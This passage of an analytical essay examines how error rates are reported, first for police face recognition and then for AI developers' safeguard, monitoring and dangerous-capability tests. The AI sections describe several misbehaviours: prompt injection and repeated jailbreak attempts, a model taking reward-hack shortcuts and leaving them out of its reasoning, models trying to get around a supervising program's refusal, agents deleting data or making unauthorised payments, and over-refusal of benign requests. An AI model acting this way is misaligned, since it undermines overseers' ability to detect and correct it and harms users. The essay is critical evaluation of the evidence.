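More recent results still show large gaps between demographic groups. In June 2026 Grother showed a chart for one Innovatrics algorithm at a fixed threshold. It falsely matched pairs of men aged 20 to 35 born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and pairs of men of the same ages born in Ghana about once in 1,550, or 15 times as often. His charts for search, with the threshold set for a false alert rate of 0.2% (1 in 500), highlight rates of 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for eastern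 European men. Anyone who saw only the 0.2% would be badly wrong about both groups. Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* reported in September 2026 that such gaps persisted in verification too.

### Look-alikes in photo line-ups

Police forces often answer worries about false matches by saying that a person checks every match. In some American cases that person has been a witness. Investigators search a database with a picture of the culprit, put the man they find into a photo line-up, and arrest him if the witness picks him out. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a larger database makes this practice more dangerous.

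The researchers used police mugshots of Black men and searched galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 pictures for each of eight "culprits", who weren't in the galleries. Each search returned the most similar stranger. The average similarity score between culprit and stranger rose from 0.18 to 0.25 to 0.41 as the gallery grew. The researchers then put each stranger into a line-up with five "fillers", pictures of other men who resembled the culprit less closely.

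The witnesses were 104 students at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. They learned a culprit's face by separating pictures of him from pictures of other men, took a one-minute break, and then saw six pictures one at a time. Each student did this for six culprits.

| Line-up | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit present | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Stranger from 500 pictures | 8% | 32% | 60% |
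| Stranger from 5,000 pictures | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| Stranger from 24,000 pictures | 20% | 42% | 38% |

With the smallest gallery, witnesses were hardly more likely to choose the stranger than any one filler, since the five fillers together drew 32% of the choices, or about 6% each. With the largest gallery, they were more than twice as likely to choose the stranger as the average filler. The difference matters because police know that the fillers are innocent, so a filler isn't harmed when a witness picks him.

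The chance that a suspect a witness picks is innocent also depends on how often the search found the real culprit. If it did so half the time, about 13% of the suspects witnesses picked would be innocent with the smallest gallery and 27% with the largest.

The 20% figure rests on rather little evidence, just 21 choices in 104 line-ups. Those line-ups involved only six culprits, so one or two unusually close look-alikes could have produced much of the increase. The largest gallery also came from a different version of the mugshot collection. Still, the explanation is simple and the similarity scores support it. Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries made witnesses more confident in wrong choices, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average confidence was 6.2 out of 10 with the largest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 5.8 with the smallest, and the difference between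 the largest and smallest could easily be due to chance.

Real databases are far larger than 24,000. Argueta and colleagues cite the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a search of 49 million photographs. An examiner chose his picture, which the software had ranked ninth, from 243 candidates. The Bipartisan Policy Center reports that Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" instead of the technology. The police work was certainly poor, but the search had also given the investigators hundreds of faces only because they resembled the thief's.

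A witness who then picks such a face adds less evidence than it seems, because the software had already chosen the man for looking like the culprit and the witness only confirms that he does. Indiana now forbids police to hold a line-up for a suspect found by face recognition unless they have other evidence against him, and the study is a good argument for that rule.

### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

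In Britain an officer or trained operator usually checks the matches. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, measured how well people detect false matches from four commercial algorithms. They compared about 2,000 people's passport-style pictures with one another and took the most similar pairs of strangers, in three bands of similarity. Pairs in the lowest band would match at a threshold with a false match rate of one in 1,000, but not at one in 10,000. Pairs in the highest would still match at one in 100,000, but not at one in a million.

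The 801 reviewers had no training in comparing faces. Each judged nine pairs of strangers and three pairs showing the same person, without knowing the software's result. They accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the lowest band and 21% of those in the highest. They recognised only 67% of the true matches, although the researchers had chosen hard ones. If police reviewers did no better, they would stop most false matches but also reject a third of the true ones.

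Stricter thresholds reduce the number of false matches that get past human reviewers, although Edakoth and colleagues warn that they increase the risk in workflows that depend on human review. Reviewers do accept a larger share of the false matches they see, but they see far fewer. A million comparisons between strangers would give about 1,000 false matches at a threshold of one in 1,000 and ten at one in 100,000. If reviewers accept 8.5% of the thousand, 85 get through. If they accept 21% of the ten, about two do. A force that wants fewer wrongful stops should still raise its threshold, but it shouldn't expect its reviewers to be as good at spotting the remaining false matches.

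The results also differed by algorithm. In the highest band, reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms and about 29% from the worst, although all four were similarly accurate by the usual measures. Edakoth and colleagues sensibly suggest that buyers take this into account, but each algorithm contributed only three pairs to that band. One pair of very similar faces could account for much of the difference, even with 200 people judging the same three pairs.

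Training probably helps. Breeden (2026), in *The ears have it in NIST's facial recognition research*, reports NIST research that found trained forensic examiners can often identify someone from one or two features. But in a 2015 experiment by White and others, cited by Argueta and colleagues, professional examiners looked at the eight closest passport pictures from a gallery of more than a million and found the right person only about 70% of the time. A later study by Clothier and others found that better algorithms made the task harder, because the strangers on the list looked more like the person being searched for.

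Police reviewers also work under worse conditions than the volunteers in Edakoth's study, who had clear pictures, no time limit and no alert that the software had found a match. In the six London trials that Fussey and Murray observed, officers stopped people after at least 41% of false alerts (14 of at most 34), about twice the rate at which untrained volunteers accepted the hardest pairs.

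## How AI developers report the failure rates of their safeguards

When OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases an AI model, it also publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they also run separate programs, called classifiers or monitors, that check what users ask and what the model does. A safeguard can miss, so that someone gets harmful help, or raise a false alarm and block a harmless request. Both published error rates depend on the test and on the total that the errors are divided by, much as they do in face recognition. The developers don't make this comparison, which is an inference from how they calculate their figures.

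### Biology refusals: 99.8% and 82.9%

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives several figures for how Astra handles dangerous requests about biology. "Dual-use" requests ask for information that has both legitimate and harmful uses, and attack prompts are written to get around the model's refusals.

| Requests | What OpenAI or SecureBio tested | Handled safely | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
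| OpenAI's severe requests | Model alone | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's dual-use requests | Model alone | 97.0% | 3.0% |
| Attack prompts, severe biology | Model alone | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Attack prompts, high-risk biology | Model alone | 97.3% | 2.7% |
| SecureBio's list of requests to refuse | Model with safeguards | 82.9% | 17.1% |

The highest failure rate comes from the only test in the table that included extra safeguards. Those safeguards are unlikely to have made the model less cautious, so the difference is probably due to the requests and to who judged the answers. OpenAI used synthetic requests, real traffic and requests from its own attack testing, and judged the answers by its own policy. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, decided for itself which requests the system should refuse. A jury of AI models then counted a reply as a refusal if it didn't answer the substance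 of the question.

SecureBio may have wanted the model to refuse some requests that OpenAI deliberately allows. If so, part of the 17.1% is a disagreement about policy, not a malfunction. When SecureBio tested an earlier model, it noted that non-refusals can vary a lot in risk. A reader would need to know how dangerous the answers behind the 17.1% were, which a refusal rate can't show.

Astra also refuses more harmless requests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of benign biology requests it wrongly refused doubled in OpenAI's tests, from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI calls this "a slight regression", because the share handled properly fell only from 98.9% to 97.8%. SecureBio found a larger rise in wrongful refusals, from 1% to 4.7%. Between the two models, the failure rate on OpenAI's severe requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%. That looks like a good trade if those requests could help somebody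 start an epidemic, though virologists whose legitimate questions are now refused may disagree.

Results on the attack prompts exaggerate Astra's improvement over earlier models. Astra refused 98.2% of the severe prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol only 10.3%, but OpenAI had set up the programs that wrote the prompts to defeat its earlier models, so, as the company says, low scores for those models are to be expected. Astra's own score could have been too high if it had only learned to recognise the attackers used in its training, so OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used there.

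The published confidence intervals imply about 400 prompts in each category, so 98.2% means roughly seven failures. The interval for that figure, 96.8% to 99.5%, accounts for chance in a test of that size but not for attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also treats the coverage of its safeguards and their robustness to attack separately, which makes sense because a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

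### When the test or the rules change

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke its usage policy, with a margin of error of 0.29 percentage points either way. This older figure averages the results from two settings, 98.45% with standard thinking and 99.06% with extended thinking, so the failure rates were 1.55% and 0.94%. Anthropic tested only in English and scored one reply to one request at a time, so the margin of error does not cover other languages, such as Welsh, or conversations that become dangerous after many messages.

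*Section 8*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card, gives an overall figure of 97.84% for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from April 2026. That is only 1.4 percentage points below the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, but the failure rate nearly tripled, from about 0.8% to 2.2%.

Anthropic had also changed the test's categories. It added one for illegal drugs, split the one for suicide and eating disorders in two, and merged two on child abuse. If each category counts equally towards the average, splitting a category doubles its weight, and merging two categories halves their combined weight. The comparison is therefore fair only if Anthropic ran both models on the same categories.

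A developer can also change what it counts as a failure. Anthropic allowed Claude Opus 5 to search source code for security flaws at all access levels, which the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model had blocked. It then made the same change in Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's September 2026 card. Answering such a request would have been a miss for Fable 5 but is correct for Fable 5.1. The change is reasonable, since people who defend software need to find its flaws, but the two models' block rates aren't comparable unless the testers apply one policy to both.

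Even a slight revision to a test can change its result. OpenAI first found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a supervising program's refusal in 5% of trials. After the company updated the test, the figure for the same model was 7.3%.

Failure rates also depend on the settings used in the test. In simulated office work, Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in 3.4% of trials, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models were tested without OpenAI's instructions on when to ask the user for permission. With those instructions, which users get by default, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%. OpenAI could therefore report a reduction of 82% or 63%, and the smaller figure is closer to what its customers would notice.

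### From percentages to people

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages meant at least 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The two groups may overlap, so adding the figures could count some people twice.

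OpenAI also reported that 0.01% of messages showed signs of psychosis or mania. That is one-seventh of the share of users, because one such message is enough to count a person, even though the rest of their messages that week may be about other topics. Both figures are valid, but the share of users better indicates how many people might need help.

These base rates estimate how many people might need a careful reply, not how many got a bad one, so they aren't failure rates. They also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since some of its users would have been in crisis anyway, and they can include only people who revealed something in a conversation. OpenAI warned that, because such conversations are rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures a lot.

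If ChatGPT had replied badly to 5% of the 1.2 million people, that would have been 60,000 people in a week. The 5% is hypothetical, and the test scores in the Astra card can't supply the real rate, because OpenAI built its self-harm and mental health tests from cases that its models were handling badly. OpenAI says the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Difficult tests are useful to engineers, who learn little from questions that every model gets right. But finding out how many people got a dangerous reply requires a random sample of real conversations and somebody qualified to judge them.

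### When almost every request is harmless

Suppose a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, and that one request in 100,000 is harmful. Out of ten million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 99 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about 1% of its flags are correct. The same base-rate formula applies to face recognition alerts.

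The share of correct flags depends heavily on the kind of harm. If the classifier instead looked for signs of psychosis or mania, which appear in one message in 10,000 by OpenAI's figure, about 9% of its flags would be right.

Published false-refusal rates are mostly higher than the 0.1% in this example. Anthropic reported a rate of 0.23% of benign requests for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. At Astra's rate of 2.2% on OpenAI's biology test, ten million requests would produce about 220,000 wrong flags, and only one flag in 2,200 would be right.

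That calculation is too pessimistic because developers don't measure false refusals on ordinary requests. Anthropic uses benign requests that "touch on sensitive areas", and a harmless question about a virus is much easier to mistake for a dangerous one than a request for a poem is. The false-flag rate across all traffic is probably far lower than 2.2%. To work out what share of flags are correct, a reader would need that rate and the share of real requests that are harmful, and test scores don't provide either.

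Developers can raise the share of flags that are correct by checking in stages. OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology or hacking, then uses a slower reasoning model to determine whether to block the answer. Suppose the first stage forwards every harmful request but only 1% of the harmless ones. The second stage receives 100 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. With the same error rates as before, it flags 99 of the harmful requests and about 100 of the harmless ones, so about half its flags are correct instead of 1%. A police force gets a similar benefit when it moves its van to a street where a larger share of passers-by are wanted. The calculation is optimistic, though, because the harmless requests that reach the second stage are the ones that look most like harmful ones.

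A wrong flag usually does less damage than a wrongful police stop. Often the user only has to wait a moment or rephrase a question. But OpenAI may also restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly set off its monitors, sometimes after human review. The company admits that this is "a coarse tool" and may catch people doing valuable security work. For those people, the share of flags that are wrong matters more than the share of all requests that are wrongly flagged.

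### Repeated attempts

Someone who is refused can try again. If a safeguard fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails at least once in k attempts is

1−(1−p)^k

If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past it at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. If the developer cuts the failure rate to 0.1%, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts to reach 63%. The calculation is the same as for false alerts on a watchlist of N pictures, with attempts in place of pictures.

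The analogy fails in one important way, because an attacker can learn from each refusal, while a passer-by isn't trying to match anybody. OpenAI tries to allow for this with automated attackers that adapt over a conversation, and it plots the results by number of attempts. The model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Anthropic has also published results by number of attempts, up to 100 for Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

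The way a safeguard is tested can greatly affect its reported failure rate, as OpenAI's figures for prompt injection show. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something like an email or a web page, meant to make an AI agent do something its user never asked for. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted such attacks 99.79% of the time, averaged over queries. The security company Gray Swan tested 1,810 selected attacks, allowing the attacker 15 attempts. At least one attempt succeeded in 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

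Repetition explains only part of the gap between 0.21% and 8.5%. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, so Gray Swan's attacks were probably harder to resist. If every scenario is equally vulnerable, 8.5% over 15 attempts implies about 0.6% per attempt and 45% over 100 attempts. But if a few weak scenarios account for all the successes, as a few people account for many false matches in face recognition, the rate might stay close to 8.5% however often the attacker tries. OpenAI's chart gives results for one, ten and 15 attempts, so readers can at least see how quickly the rate rises.

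What a result of zero shows also depends on what counts as an attempt. OpenAI tested "dots", its always-on agents, in 100 simulated runs that together delivered 16,600 malicious emails, none of which succeeded. If the emails were independent, the true success rate is probably below 0.02% per email. If the emails within a run tended to succeed or fail together, there were only 100 independent observations, and the rate could be as high as 3% per run. The effective number of observations is presumably between 100 and 16,600. In the police trials, where each volunteer walked past the cameras ten times, it likewise fell between the number of volunteers and the number of walks.

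Repeated attempts also give the developer more chances to notice the attacker. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failed attempt carries a 5% chance of a ban. The attacker then has about a 17% chance of succeeding before being banned, compared with near certainty if attempts were unlimited. Developers therefore have good reason to monitor accounts as well as single requests, although monitoring accounts helps less if a banned user can easily open another one.

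One success may not be enough for an attacker to cause harm. OpenAI says it worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of its biology safeguards, because it thinks an attacker would need tailored help over many steps. That seems plausible for a novice trying to make a pathogen, but it would offer little reassurance where one answer could do the damage. A chart of first successes doesn't show which situation applies.

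### Fewer mentions and more shortcuts

A count of bad behaviour can fall because the behaviour has become harder to see. Google gave an example in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. These shortcuts, also called reward hacks, are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended.

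According to Google's safety report, quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in a model's reasoning during training. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% fall seems to measure how often certain words appeared, which needn't change in step with the number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed. A 61% fall in that number wouldn't fit the other figures. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 888 of them. A 61% fall would leave 346 mentioned. If those were 63.6% of the total at the end, the total would have dropped to about 540, but judging by the signs in the solutions, it rose. If the total instead rose by 26%, to 1,260, the model would have mentioned about 800 and taken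 about 460 silently. Openly discussed shortcuts would then have fallen by only about 10%, while silent ones quadrupled.

On those assumptions, a monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned, and no others, would have shown a 10% improvement while the problem got 26% worse. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty led the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning. The percentages come from a small run that didn't contribute to any model Google released, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

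The same doubt applies to one of OpenAI's headline results. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and used a monitor to look for misbehaviour. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's tasks (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). OpenAI correctly describes this as 53% fewer flags for Astra.

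But flags aren't the same as misbehaviour. OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and it found in other tests that Astra's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's. If the monitor caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. A drop that large seems unlikely, because OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions are obvious even to a monitor that can't see the reasoning. Astra is probably better behaved, but how much better is uncertain.

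The low rate also depends on how OpenAI defines "serious". The monitor flagged less severe problems, such as overstating success, in 13.62% of Astra's tasks (about one in seven). It flagged serious problems in about one in 1,600.

AI developers have one advantage over the police because they can create failures on purpose and count how many their monitors catch. OpenAI did this for the program that approves or blocks actions by its dots. It edited real records to produce 30 forbidden actions of each of six kinds, and separately counted how many of 5,000 unedited requests the program blocked. The edited records correspond to the seeded volunteers in police trials, and the unedited requests to ordinary passers-by. With only 30 cases of each kind, the program could catch every one and still miss up to about 10% of such actions in the long run. The edited cases may also be easier to spot than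 a real agent's mistakes.

### Why developers publish only summaries

The safeguards chapter of the Astra card is a "public summary" of a longer internal report. OpenAI says the full version contains details unsuitable for publication, including information that might help attackers. For the same reason, it doesn't publish the detailed biological attack scenarios used to test its safeguards, though it has shown them to selected outsiders for comment. Other summaries are short because the developer did less testing. Anthropic ran what it called an "abridged evaluation" for the release of Claude Opus 4.1, an update to an existing model.

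Privacy also limits the records that developers keep. OpenAI promises some customers that it won't keep their data, so it can't always explain afterwards why its monitor paused a conversation. South Wales Police had a similar problem in the Bridges case, because its system had deleted the data of people who didn't match.

Developers have good reason to keep secret the exact rules of a classifier or a list of attacks that nearly worked, but they have less reason to withhold totals. An attacker would learn little from the number of flags in a month, the share that reviewers judged correct, or the number of accounts restored after mistaken bans. A detailed breakdown of miss rates could show attackers where to concentrate, but a developer could still publish an overall miss rate and let outside testers check the breakdown under confidentiality.

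## How AI developers report dangerous-capability tests

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much dangerous help a model could give if nothing stopped it, whereas a safeguard test measures how often the model does give such help. Testers therefore often switch the safeguards off for a capability evaluation. Developers use the results to decide what protection the model needs before release.

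The public usually sees only a short verdict on a dangerous-capability test, such as "below the threshold". In face recognition, the match threshold is a number, and testers can rerun saved video with a different one. A capability threshold is usually a written description of what a model would have to be able to do, so someone has to judge whether the test results meet it.

### From a score to a verdict

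Each step of a dangerous-capability test can change the reported result. Testers choose tasks that stand in for the harm they are worried about. They give the model instructions, tools and a computing budget, let it attempt each task one or more times, and score the attempts. They then compare the score with human performance or with a score fixed beforehand, and the developer decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

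A model's score on a hacking test can depend heavily on how many attempts it is allowed. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen hacking tests to assess Anthropic's Claude Mythos models in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). In some of these tests, a model has to succeed on its first attempt, while in OpenAI's simulated network attacks, it passes if any of 16 attempts works. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts would score 10% under the first rule and, by the formula for repeated attempts in the previous section, 81% under the second.

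Scores on dangerous-capability tests also depend on which total the testers divide by. A test called ExploitGym contains 898 real software flaws, but its creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of them can be exploited in the way the test requires. Epoch AI therefore took 65%, or about 584 flaws, as the highest possible score. A model that exploited 292 flaws would score 33% if the testers divided by all of them and 50% if they divided by those thought to be exploitable.

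Some of the disagreement about Mythos Preview arose because people had tested different versions of it. An early version was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 was much stronger. The people who saw little difference between the two companies' models had tested the early version, and they were right about it.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

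An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then exploit it. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both, and Epoch AI agreed about the exploiting. On Epoch AI's index combining the tests, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

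The choice of tests also affected this result. Both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests, so the gap between them became clear only on newer, harder ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a similar pattern in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, with "continued improvement" on self-contained hacking puzzles and "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps.

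Epoch AI had no flaw-finding test that was still hard enough, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations had made public. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. This is weaker evidence for Anthropic's claim than it looks, because Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million in credits for organisations to search their software with the model. If the organisations did four times as much searching in May and found 3.6 times as many flaws, each search found fewer flaws on average. Like an arrest count without the number of faces scanned, a count of flaws shows that the searches were useful but not how good the model is at finding them.

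Mythos Preview's results on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, show the base-rate problem again. The model reported five possible flaws, and four of them (80%) were false alarms, yet curl's maintainers remarked on how few false alarms there were. As in the British railway pilot, even a few false alarms can make up most of the reports when there is little to find. That was probably the case here, because the maintainers had already checked the code heavily with other AI tools.

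### Half the time

The best-known measure of AI ability comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its "time horizon" is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

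Headlines often omit the 50% success rate. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, wrote that models could "now complete" tasks that take an expert a full working week. A reader could easily think this means the models usually succeed. Twenty-seven hours is also only about three and a half working days, though Faisal's figure of a week may come from a different set of METR's tasks.

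To calculate a horizon, METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls off. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. In August 2025, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The ratio between them is about 5.5, which makes β about 0.8. The table applies the same ratio to a model with a 27-hour horizon.

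| Success rate | GPT-5 | Model with a 27-hour horizon, if β is the same |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | About 5 hours |
| 99% | About 30 seconds (extrapolated) | About 6 minutes |

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The bottom row is therefore only an illustration, but it shows that "27 hours", "5 hours" and "6 minutes" could all describe the same model.

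The right success rate depends on how someone will use the model. An employer who has to find and repair every failure would care more about the 80% or 99% figure. A hacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so even the 50% horizon may be too strict for judging danger.

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore doesn't mean that the model has an even chance at each task. Someone who knew which of these groups a task belonged to could predict the result much better than the 50% figure suggests.

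The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applied to the new tasks, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

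A constant doubling time for AI time horizons doesn't necessarily mean that models are improving at a constant rate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For these systems, a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult than a two-minute one, but difficulty rose steadily with length after that. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

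It is harder to tell how far these results carry over to ordinary work. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of a few hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. The gap widens at higher success rates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimated that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from test scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

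Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading about real work. That seems too harsh on METR, which has long said its tasks are tidier than most jobs, but a fair criticism of anyone who reads a 27-hour horizon as three days of an employee's time. Some of METR's new tests called for judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI had a similar result when it gave six models tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two that led its general index of AI ability, met the standard it expects of employees, according to Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

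### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that model how a scientist would make a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

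Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). "No significant difference" is an accurate description, but the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

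The researchers planned the trial assuming that AI would raise the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, a 2.15-fold increase. That ratio lies inside the interval, so the trial could not rule out the relative effect it was designed to find. It did rule out the expected absolute gain of about 22 percentage points, because a simple calculation from the results puts the upper limit at about seven. Success was so rare in both groups that even a large multiple would have meant only a few more people succeeding. The ratio may matter more for biosecurity, because doubling a small number of people able to make a dangerous virus could roughly double the danger.

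The researchers estimated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. A non-significant result from such a trial does not show that there is no effect, just as a finding of "no significant bias" in police software does not show that the software is unbiased.

There were some signs of a benefit: 69% succeeded at growing cells with AI, compared with 55% without it. The p-value was 0.059, but it came from a one-sided test that looked only for an improvement. A two-sided test would give roughly twice that, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 stages, but these results weren't independent, since nobody could reach a later stage without passing the earlier ones.

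Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that the average benefit is probably modest and that effects above 2.6 times are unlikely. That conclusion is reasonable for an average task done by untrained users with those models. It doesn't set a limit on what a skilled user could do with a model from late 2026, and the researchers warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate.

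By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), published the same month, reported as its headline result that novices with AI were "4.16×" more accurate on biology tasks done at a computer. That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. On one test, which asked for long answers about virology, novices with AI did no better than those without.

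The two studies are compatible. A beginner can get a correct answer from a chatbot and still contaminate the cells, and participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But a model would look more dangerous if its developer cited only the computer tests than if the developer cited only the laboratory trial.

### "Below the threshold"

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In November 2026 the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that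 such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

Anthropic had also judged that two earlier models had not crossed CB-2, but with different degrees of confidence. It called its verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". A table that listed both models as "CB-2: not crossed" would omit these qualifications, which are the most useful part of what Anthropic said.

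Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview show how the choice of human comparison can decide whether a model passes. They included probing by experts, trials in which people worked with the model's help, and automated tests. *Section 2*, a summary of that part of the system card, reports that in one automated test, on predicting what genetic sequences do, the model's average score was above the 75th percentile of leading American specialists but didn't consistently match the 90th. The model therefore passed only if the 75th percentile, rather than the 90th, counts as "expert". Neither comparison settles whether the model could replace a rare expert, who has to do much more than predict what sequences do.

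*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review, points out that Anthropic still relied heavily on people when it assessed Mythos 5.1. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Tests with human experts are probably better at showing whether a model can replace an expert, but they are slow and expensive, and a few experts may disagree. Because new models come out every few months, a developer will be tempted to rely on older results.

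Anthropic has also revised its thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. There may be good reasons for the changes, but two findings of "not crossed" are comparable only if they use the same threshold.

In practice, Anthropic adds protections before a model crosses CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that the company added protections for both thresholds to Mythos 5, although it judged that the model had reached only the lower one. The post proposes warning levels in between, based on how far a model removes particular obstacles to making a weapon. Readers would learn more from these levels than from a yes or no, but developers would have to make a similar judgement at each one.

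### What outside reviewers concluded

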